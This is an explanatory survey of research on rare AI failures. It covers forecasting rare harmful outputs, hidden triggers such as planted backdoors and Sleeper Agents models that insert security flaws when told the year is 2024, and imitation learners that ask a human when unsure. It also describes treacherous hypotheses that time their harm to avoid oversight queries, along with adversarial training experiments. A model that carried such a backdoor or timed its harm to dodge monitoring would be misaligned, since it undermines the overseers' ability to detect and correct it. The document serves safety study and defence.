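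It may eventually be possible to estimate the probability of a rare failure without sampling. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate how the distribution of a network's internal values changes from layer to layer. With the computing power needed for about 5,700 samples, their method estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error under 30%. It remained better than the alternatives down to roughly one in 50 million. But these networks were untrained, with random parameters. The calculation relies on the parameters being independent, and training makes them depend on one another. The researchers leave trained networks as an open problem.

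### Making the failure common first

Reichherzer and colleagues have a method for full-sized language models. It works when developers have fine-tuned a model to make a failure rarer and still have the original. Let $p_0(u)$ be the original model's probability for the next token $u$, and $p_{-1}(u)$ the fine-tuned model's. They define a family of models in between and beyond:

$$\ln p_\alpha(u)=\ln p_0(u)+\alpha\big[\ln p_0(u)-\ln p_{-1}(u)\big]-\ln Z_\alpha$$

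where $Z_\alpha$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting $\alpha=-1$ gives the fine-tuned model and $\alpha=0$ the original. Larger values exaggerate the difference in the opposite direction, so the failure becomes common. In the password example, 124 of 1,024 attempts failed at $\alpha=4.5$. The method then measures how fast the logarithm of the failure rate is changing at that point and follows a straight line back to the model that people will use.

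Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. The worst were about eight times too low and five times too high. The lowest rates were a few in 100,000. A tester would seldom see a failure that rare, but a billion decisions would produce tens of thousands of them.

The researchers also tried importance sampling on the same attempts. It was accurate when a failure could take only one form, but it was sometimes far off in longer programs. One estimate was 1.3% of the true rate because the exaggerated model had made none of the mistakes that the real one makes. A tester couldn't tell from the estimate that it was too low. The straight-line method can also go wrong if the trend curves, and neither method helps with a failure that the fine-tuning did nothing to suppress.

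### Forecasting from the ten worst queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) extrapolates from a small test to a large deployment with *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics used to predict floods and other record events. Most of the work concerned whether Claude models would reveal dangerous information about chemicals and biological substances, or choose power-seeking actions in multiple-choice questions.

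A test with no failures still provides information about near misses. For each query, Jones and colleagues measure the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with a one-in-10,000 chance of eliciting that behaviour will nearly always get a safe answer, but it is much more worrying than a query with a one-in-a-trillion chance.

Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that a fraction $1/n$ of queries exceed, which is roughly the highest we would expect among $n$ queries. The method assumes that for large $n$

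$$\ln\frac{1}{n}\;=\;a\,\psi+b,\qquad \psi=-\ln\big(-\ln Q(n)\big)$$

and finds $a$ and $b$ by fitting a straight line to the ten highest values in the test. In other words, $-\ln Q$ shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the line gives one in a million for 100 queries and one in 10,000 for 1,000 queries. Then $-\ln Q$ has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. Two more reductions of a third give 4.1, so among 100,000 queries we would expect the worst to have about a 1.7% chance of producing the behaviour.

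Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries was too low 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about dangerous information were within a factor of ten of the truth.

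They also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment would show the behaviour, which can be high even if no single query is very risky. Their largest simulated deployment had 500,000 queries. They expect the method to extend to billions, but haven't tested it beyond about a thousandfold increase from test queries to deployment queries. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would be a millionfold increase.

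The forecasts depend on the shape of the tail, and ten points give little information about it. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) proposes a protocol for catching false positives in estimates of this kind. In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) analysed the errors of the method that Jones and colleagues use and found that it normally overestimates risk, which is the safer direction, but can underestimate it when the test misses a rare and especially dangerous kind of query.

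In one experiment, a program had to cross a grid, and about 0.15% of the grids were full of traps. A small test contained 0.15 such grids on average, and the deployment contained about three. The test therefore had about an 86% chance of containing none, while the deployment had about a 95% chance of containing at least one. When the test contains none, its ten worst results all come from easy grids, so the line fitted to them reflects the risk on easy grids rather than the risk from traps.

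Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning a model so that its failures become easier to forecast. In a game where a small language model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecasting error about sixtyfold and also made leaks much less likely. Their first version often made the forecasts accurate by making the model worse, so they blocked any change that would raise the risk on a query. But the training data included the dangerous kind of query, so the result doesn't show that the method would help with a kind nobody had thought of.

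### Triggers that no test contains

Each of these estimates applies to a particular distribution of inputs, and a failure may depend on a condition that never occurs in that distribution. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a system that knows it will receive a particular input that provides a good opportunity to cause harm. If the testers don't know about that input, or can't produce it, they can't find out how the system would respond to it.

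Testers could use a distribution broad enough to include every possible input. Wu and Hilton suggest this as a way to look for deceptive alignment, with a definition of catastrophe so strict that no model would meet it by accident. But if the trigger were one specific sequence of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, a random sequence would match it with a probability of about $10^{-94}$, which testers would have to distinguish from zero. The methods Wu and Hilton compared were often unreliable at $10^{-9}$.

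Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can plant a hidden behaviour in it that testing won't reveal. Nobody else could feasibly find, by querying the classifier, even one input on which it differs from an honestly trained one, so the two would have almost exactly the same average error on any test that someone could practically run. For some restricted kinds of model, the planted behaviour is undetectable even to someone who can inspect all the parameters and the training data.

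*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) gives a less perfectly hidden example. Its language models were trained to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 but to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. This behaviour survived standard safety training, including adversarial training, which searches for a model's failures and trains the model on them. A test that mentioned only 2023 would not have revealed it.

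In both cases someone planted the behaviour, so neither shows that ordinary imitation learning produces it. An imitator that learned the wrong rule for fraud warnings would also be much easier to catch, because nobody would have designed its trigger to be hard to guess.

Testers can also examine more than a model's outputs. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed.

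## Can an imitator be trained or designed to avoid catastrophes?

An imitator that can recognise the situations it might get wrong can ask before acting, so it doesn't have to predict the demonstrator correctly in every dangerous situation. Developers can also search for dangerous situations during training, or give errors more weight when the stakes are high.

### Acting only when the plausible models agree

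In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda design an imitator that can ask the demonstrator to make a decision. Like the Bayesian mixture, it starts with a weighted list of models, which are hypotheses about the demonstrator. It updates the weights using only the demonstrator's own decisions.

At each decision, the imitator ranks the models by weight. A model counts as plausible if it has at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it, and uses the probability left over to query the demonstrator:

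$$q(a\mid s)=\min_{\nu\ \text{plausible}}\nu(a\mid s),\qquad \theta(s)=1-\sum_a q(a\mid s)$$

Suppose three plausible models of the expenses worker give a 90%, 80% and 70% chance of approving a certain hotel bill, and otherwise predict a rejection. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability any of the models gives it, so it approves the bill 70% of the time, rejects it 10% of the time, and asks the worker the remaining 20% of the time. If one plausible model predicts with certainty that the worker would click through a fraud warning and another predicts with certainty that the worker would stop, the lowest probability for each action is zero, so the imitator always asks. An imitator that averaged these two models equally would click through half the time.

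As long as the true model is plausible, $q(a\mid s)$ is at most the demonstrator's probability $p(a\mid s)$. Queries add $\theta(s)\,p(a\mid s)$, because the demonstrator chooses the action when queried. The total is therefore at most $(1+\theta(s))$ times the demonstrator's probability, so it is zero for anything the demonstrator would never do.

The true model must therefore stop being plausible before the imitator can cause a catastrophe that the demonstrator never would. If the true model's prior weight is $w$, the chance that it ever stops being plausible is at most $\alpha/w$. This is because the weight would have to fall to $\alpha$, which means its reciprocal would have to reach $1/\alpha$. The reciprocal starts at $1/w$ and never rises on average as evidence arrives, so its chance of ever getting that high is at most $\alpha/w$. With $w$ at one in a million and $\alpha$ at one in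 a billion, the chance is at most 0.1%, however many decisions the imitator makes.

The guarantee is much weaker for events that the demonstrator might cause. Let $b$ be the demonstrator's probability of causing some bad event within $t$ decisions, and let $|\mathcal{A}|$ be the number of possible actions. The imitator's probability of causing the event while the true model stays plausible is at most

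$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\ln\frac{t^2 s}{27b}-3\ln\ln\!\left(1+\frac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3b^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3},\qquad s=|\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

This goes to zero as $b$ does, but extremely slowly, because $b$ appears only inside logarithms.

The same quantity $s$ limits how often the imitator queries. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of a query at decision $t$, the expected sum of $\theta_t^3$ over all time is at most $s$. The frequency of queries therefore goes to zero, although the total number may keep growing. For example, $\theta_t=1/\sqrt{t}$ satisfies a limit of this kind and gives about 2,000 queries in the first million decisions.

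The paper illustrates the design with a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. A client quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator starts with 531,441 equally weighted models of the agent, and $\alpha$ is $10^{-14}$. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator queried the agent about 487 times per run on average, for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit.

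The theorems guarantee far less than this. In the example, $s$ is about $2\times10^{50}$, so the limit on queries is useless in practice. The bound on the probability of bad events is below 100% only if the agent's own probability of causing them is less than about $e^{-6\times10^{19}}$. But the chance that the true model ever stops being plausible is at most about five in a billion.

All these results assume that the true demonstrator is on the list of models, which is often unrealistic, according to the paper. If every model on the list makes the same wrong prediction about the fraud warning, their agreement leads the imitator to click through without asking. Developers also have to set $\alpha$ well below $w$ without knowing $w$, and the paper has no general advice on estimating it.

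### A thousand hypotheses and one bad decision

In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano questioned the number of queries. He imagined $N$ hypotheses about a human, only one of them true, and $N$ decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one decision, all the wrong hypotheses favor the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, one wrong hypothesis implies that the correct action would be catastrophic, and the rest favor the correct action.

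At the start, every decision looks the same to the imitator, with $N-1$ hypotheses in favor of an action and one against it. Following the majority would be right on every decision except one, where it would be catastrophic. Christiano concluded that the imitator would have to query the human on every decision, so the number of queries would grow in proportion to $1/w$.

Cohen replied that the decisions aren't quite symmetrical, because earlier queries rule out some wrong hypotheses, but he agreed with the conclusion and said the bound he had proved was worse. With 1,000 hypotheses, each query before the catastrophic decision rules out one wrong hypothesis, and the query on that decision rules out the rest. If the catastrophic decision is equally likely to come at any point, the imitator needs about 500 queries on average and 999 at most. That is manageable, but $1/w$ queries would be impossible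 if $w$ were close to Christiano's guess of $2^{-10^{14}}$ for a real person.

Christiano also asked what it would take to keep the imitator's chance of catastrophe within a small percentage of the demonstrator's. He thought the number of queries must grow at least in inverse proportion to that percentage, so a margin of 0.1% would take at least ten times as many queries as a margin of 1%. Cohen thought his approach could achieve such a margin but hadn't proved it. He doubted that the number of queries could grow more slowly than Christiano suggested, but hadn't ruled it out.

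### Outvoting the malign hypotheses

Vanessa Kosoy, another AI alignment researcher, replied with an algorithm that needs far fewer queries if malign hypotheses, which predict well until they can cause harm, have little prior weight. Kosoy's simplified version has two possible actions, and each hypothesis predicts one of them with certainty. The developers know that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least $\delta$ and that the malign hypotheses have a combined prior weight of at most $\epsilon$. They discard any hypothesis with a prior weight below $\delta$.

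At each decision, the algorithm adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict each action. If all of them agree, or if one action leads by more than $\epsilon$, it takes that action without querying the human. Otherwise it queries the human and removes every hypothesis whose prediction was wrong. An action that leads by more than $\epsilon$ would still win without the malign hypotheses. Kosoy assumes that following the non-malign hypotheses would then be safe, and that querying never makes things worse.

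The algorithm queries only when the vote is close, so at first each answer removes about half the surviving weight. After about $\log_2(1/\epsilon)$ queries, the total has fallen to roughly $\epsilon$. From then on, each query removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of at least $\delta$, so there can be only about $\epsilon/\delta$ more:

$$\text{number of queries}\;\approx\;\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\frac{\epsilon}{\delta}$$

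Suppose the malign hypotheses have a total weight of $2^{-20}$ (about one in a million) and the true one has a weight of $2^{-30}$ (about one in a billion). The algorithm needs about 20 queries in the first stage and 1,000 in the second. If the number of queries grew as $1/w$, it would need about a billion. In Christiano's example the algorithm saves no queries, because every hypothesis except the true one is malign and $\epsilon/\delta$ is 999.

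Ordinary recordings can replace the early queries, but they can't reduce the ratio $\epsilon/\delta$ if the malign hypotheses fit the recordings as well as the true hypothesis does.

Christiano agreed that this settled the number of queries for a Bayesian imitator of a human who always acts the same way in the same situation. For a human who acts partly at random, he expected the number to grow with $\epsilon^2/\delta^2$, which would be about a million in this example.

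### How large is the ratio?

Christiano still thought there was a significant probability that $\epsilon/\delta$ was $2^{100}$ or more, which would mean at least $10^{30}$ queries. The ratio would be that large if an honest model's description were only 100 bits longer than a treacherous one's, a difference of one part in ten billion for a model that takes a trillion bits to describe. Cohen's best guess was that the honest model would be shorter. They disagreed about how likely malign hypotheses are, as in the dispute over the universal prior.

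Cohen pointed out that a single treacherous model with many times the weight of the true model isn't a problem, because one query is enough to stop it. Christiano replied that if a treacherous model is 100 bits shorter than the true one, there must be about $2^{100}$ variants of it that are also shorter, because one could make them by adding spare bits to it. These variants would require many queries only if they made their mistakes at different times.

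Cohen expected many treacherous models to choose the same few valuable moments, so one query could catch many of them. But Christiano argued that competent ones would avoid moments when the imitator was likely to query. If there were a billion treacherous models and the developers could make only a billion queries, he thought the harm would be at least comparable to the harm possible at the billionth-best opportunity.

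His second worry was how much computation the imitator would need. He expected efficient learning algorithms to run one hypothesis most of the time, so comparing many could multiply the computation for each decision by $\epsilon/\delta$. Kosoy thought efficient algorithms could probably consider several plausible hypotheses. One suggestion was to train a second network to make the opposite prediction and see how much harder it was to train.

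The third was whether it is safe to wait for an answer. If 1,000 copies of the expenses imitator see the new bank's website on the same morning, they may all query the same worker. At a minute per answer, the last copy would wait almost 17 hours. Christiano worried about a larger version of this, in which all the well-behaved AI systems in the world stop at once. Kosoy suggested starting with a single AI project that researches how to organise the world, rather than trillions of robots that all need supervision.

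Another commenter thought that most of the danger comes from differences between real training and Bayesian updating. The number of queries doesn't measure that danger, because an imitator can request help only if it detects that plausible models disagree.

### Judging by similar situations

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell avoid weighing hypotheses about the whole world. Their agent compares each new situation with ones in which it has already queried a human, whom they call the mentor. They assume *local generalization*, which means that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as safe as asking again. Let $\mu(x,a)$ be the chance that action $a$ avoids catastrophe in situation $x$, and let $\pi(x)$ be the mentor's choice there. For some constant $L$,

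$$\big|\mu(x,\pi(x))-\mu(x,\pi(x'))\big|\;\le\; L\,\|x-x'\|$$

where $\|x-x'\|$ is the distance between the two situations. The agent's chance of surviving the whole run is the product of its chances at each decision.

The paper first proves that this assumption isn't enough. In the worst case, an agent that queries the mentor on a shrinking share of decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

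In the proof, situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, which is divided into sections. The right action in one section gives no information about the right action in any other. Suppose $L$ is 1, there are 10,000 sections, and the agent has queried in 1,000 of them. It has to guess between two actions in each of the other 9,000. A wrong guess causes a catastrophe with a probability of at most one in 20,000, and one in 40,000 on average. Over a million decisions, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is only about one in 77,000.

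The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough for ordinary online learning. The algorithm then keeps a weighted list of policies and lowers the weight of those that mispredict the mentor. It queries the mentor at random some of the time, and also whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. The weighting and random queries limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance-based queries limit how dangerous each mistake can be.

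The agent's total extra chance of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, then goes to zero as the planned run gets longer, and so does the share of decisions on which it queries the mentor. An ordinary regret bound guarantees only that the average loss per decision shrinks.

But the extra risk of catastrophe shrinks very slowly when describing a situation takes many numbers. If it takes $n$ numbers, the extra risk over $T$ decisions shrinks as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million decisions, the extra risk is about 1% when $n=1$, with queries on 10% of decisions. When $n=10$, it is about 52%, with queries on 72% of decisions, and halving it would take about two million times as many decisions.

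*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect which situations come next. The agent never restarts, and it has to earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe. The paper's "Heaven or Hell" problem illustrates the difficulty: one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever, and the other leads to low reward forever.

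Under some earlier guarantees, an agent in Hell counts as successful because it does as well as anyone could from there. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts where the agent started and makes every decision. They prove that the average shortfall in reward and the rate of queries both go to zero, under assumptions like those in the earlier paper. Plaut acknowledges that the algorithm needs exact distances between situations, which is unrealistic. For the expenses imitator, two web pages that look almost identical may need opposite actions.

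### When nobody can answer

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent with no mentor. At each step, the agent either follows a policy it learned earlier or abstains, which always gives zero reward. The policy works well in familiar situations but can do unlimited harm in unfamiliar ones. Abstaining is safe, but the agent doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted.

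Recklessly trying the policy even once can provably make the expected loss infinite, if extreme situations are common enough. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, there is no safe way to learn, and an agent that always abstains may miss many good opportunities. One algorithm acts only within a certain distance of the most familiar situation, and stops acting in any region where the results are bad enough. The distance is larger for longer planned runs, so the agent accepts more risk when it has more to gain from learning.

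An imitator that doesn't act when it is uncertain needs a fallback that is always safe. Delaying a payment until the next day is usually safe, but stopping a self-driving car in the fast lane of a motorway is dangerous.

### Asking for help in practice

In experiments, agents have struggled most with recognising when to ask for help. Plaut reports a 2026 test in CoinRun, the video game in which an agent learned to run to the right-hand wall instead of collecting the coin. The agent could ask for help at any step, after which an expert played the rest of the level. The researchers tried several methods for detecting unfamiliar situations. One of these, which used an ensemble of networks, did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask.

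In one of the two best methods, the agent asked the expert for help whenever its most likely action had a low probability. In the other, it asked at random with a fixed probability at every step, so it got help more often on levels that took a long time. Asking at random helped only because running to the wall is harmless. If touching the wall had killed the agent, help would often have come too late.

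An earlier version of the experiment, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), measured performance at different rates of asking for help. It didn't include a penalty for the supervisor's time in the reward, because the size of that penalty varies so much between applications.

Plaut also describes a test of 12 language models acting as agents on 144 simulated tasks. Adding a paragraph about when to quit a risky task to the agents' instructions raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Merely mentioning that the agent could quit raised safety by 0.17. Another language model did the scoring, and the experiment didn't separate the effect of quitting from that of a general reminder to be careful.

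Training beyond imitation may make it harder to set the threshold for asking. In a multiple-choice test of 15 language models, those without chat training were well calibrated, so answers they gave a 90% probability were right about 90% of the time. Those with chat training were poorly calibrated, but their probabilities still helped to predict which answers were right. A developer could therefore choose a threshold by experiment, but couldn't assume that answers given a 99% probability would be right 99% of the time.

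### Searching for catastrophes before they happen

If nobody will be available to answer in time, the imitator has to learn the right responses in advance. In 2016 Christiano proposed a framework for this. During training, the developers have an *oracle*, such as a careful human reviewer, that can label any transcript of observations and actions as catastrophic or not. The oracle can judge invented transcripts, so training can start before the AI takes any real actions. Once the AI is in use, there is no time to consult the oracle, and a single catastrophe counts as total failure.

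A transcript counts as catastrophic only if the AI made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible enough that it should have handled them well. Christiano assumes that some policy never produces such a transcript, whatever the environment does, and wants the AI to do as well as the best such policy. A commenter pointed out that the oracle therefore has to judge decisions as well as outcomes, since an environment might show the AI a disaster that no action could have prevented.

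With unlimited computing power, the developers could run the AI in every possible environment, add any catastrophic transcript to its training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until they found none. But the number of environments grows exponentially with the length of a run. If any of ten screens could appear at each of the expenses imitator's 20 decisions, there would be $10^{20}$ possible sequences. Checking a billion of them per second would take about 3,200 years.

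*Adversarial training* replaces this complete search with a second learner, the adversary, which acts as the environment. It wins if it provokes a catastrophe, and each win becomes a training example. The developers start a real run only after the adversary has failed some number of times in a row. They hope that if the adversary can't provoke a catastrophe, the real world won't either.

In 2018 Christiano explained why this may not be enough. Suppose it takes $2^N$ seconds to find the $N$th failure. The 16th would take about 18 hours and the 30th about 34 years. The real world is much more complex than any training procedure, so it is likely to expose failures the adversary missed.

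The oracle also has to recognise catastrophes. A powerful AI might take harmful actions that look harmless to a person, so Christiano wanted the oracle to be a team of humans and AIs more capable than the system in training. For example, an adversary that can produce convincing fraud warnings is of little use if the reviewer can't tell that a payment is fraudulent.

### Injuries in fan fiction

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tested the idea on a language model that continued short passages of fan fiction. They defined a catastrophe as a continuation in which a character gets hurt. A second network, the classifier, blocked continuations that it scored as too likely to describe an injury. Contractors then tried to write injuries that the classifier would let through, and the researchers trained the classifier on these examples.

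Adversarial training made the classifier harder to fool, but people could still fool it. Contractors with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements took an average of 26 minutes to find a failure, up from 13. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44.

On ordinary examples, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after adversarial training. It kept the miss rate this low partly by being very cautious, blocking about a quarter of harmless continuations. This had little effect on the quality of the stories because the generator could try again, which isn't possible after sending a payment.

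The project aimed to build a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell. Daniel Ziegler later wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022) that it "fell well short of that target". Adversarial training hadn't lowered the failure rate on random examples, and some glaring failures remained. A colleague took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%.

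dmz attributes this partly to the training examples. Most were borderline, because the contractors had to make the classifier as confident as possible that there was no injury. The researchers also updated the model only once while collecting examples with the improved tool, so contractors could keep using the same tricks. The classifier may have learned to recognise signs of these attacks, which would make the attacks harder without making it safer on anything else. The results therefore show that this attempt failed, but not that a better one would.

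The classifier could also fail because it doesn't understand a sentence. dmz suggests studying catastrophes that require competence, since an AI capable of causing one should also be capable of learning not to. This approach might help with malign failures, but an imitator could also ruin a company without any special competence, for example by clicking through a fraud warning.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists adversarial training among the techniques that can reduce failure rates, but says that none yet ensures that AI systems are reliable enough for critical uses.

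### Proofs and inspection

Christiano discussed two other approaches that don't depend on finding each failure by trial and error. *Verification* means searching for a mathematical proof that no input makes the system behave catastrophically. Proving anything about a large network is very hard, and developers would also need a precise definition of catastrophe. He suggested that a slow, trusted model could serve as the definition and help check a faster model.

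*Transparency* means examining how a network reaches its decisions. If developers find that an imitator stops at warnings only because they are red, they could test it on a blue warning without waiting for one to turn up. They could also let the adversary change the network's internal state directly, although an adversary with too much control could make any network fail.

Training against every problem that inspection finds is risky, because it may leave only the problems that inspection can't detect. Christiano thought developers who weren't very confident in their methods should treat finding such a problem as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

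### Giving costly errors more weight

A simpler change is to weight each error by how much it could cost. If $c(s_t)$ is the stakes of the decision in situation $s_t$, the imitator trains on

$$-\sum_t c(s_t)\,\ln q(a_t\mid s_t)$$

instead of ordinary log loss. For the expenses imitator, the annual transfer of reserves gets 25 million times the weight of a routine claim. If errors are equally likely on every decision, this raises the transfer's share of the training loss from one part in 125,000 to 99.5%, which matches its share of the expected financial loss.

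However, the weights don't add examples of the transfer. Statisticians measure the information in a weighted sample by its *effective sample size*, the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. With these weights, a year of recordings with one transfer has an effective sample size of 1.01, so it is little better than a single example. A network could memorise that transfer and still get the next one wrong. Recording more transfers, or simulating some, would help more than raising the weight further.

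Jessica Taylor, who proposed quantilization, suggested a way to find a safe policy with fewer trials. The learner practises where catastrophes do no harm, and picks many of its practice situations using a guess about where catastrophes are likely. It then corrects for how often those situations really occur, and caps the penalty so that a few terrible results don't dominate.

Suppose the penalty for a catastrophe is a million times the largest ordinary reward. Under a standard bound, the number of trials grows with the square of the range of rewards, which gives a factor of about a trillion, though a commenter suspected that a simpler method would bring this factor closer to a million. Taylor's method replaces the trillion with about 144 if the guess never understates any situation's share of the risk by more than a factor of ten and the learner has to get within 0.1 of the best policy's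 average reward.

This condition must hold for every policy the learner might choose and every situation that could occur, and one policy must carry no risk. The learner must also know how often each situation will occur in use. Weighting by stakes has a similar weakness, because developers who mistake a fraud warning for an ordinary pop-up will give it the weight of a $2 error. If their guess about dangerous situations omits the warning, practice situations drawn from that guess will never include it.
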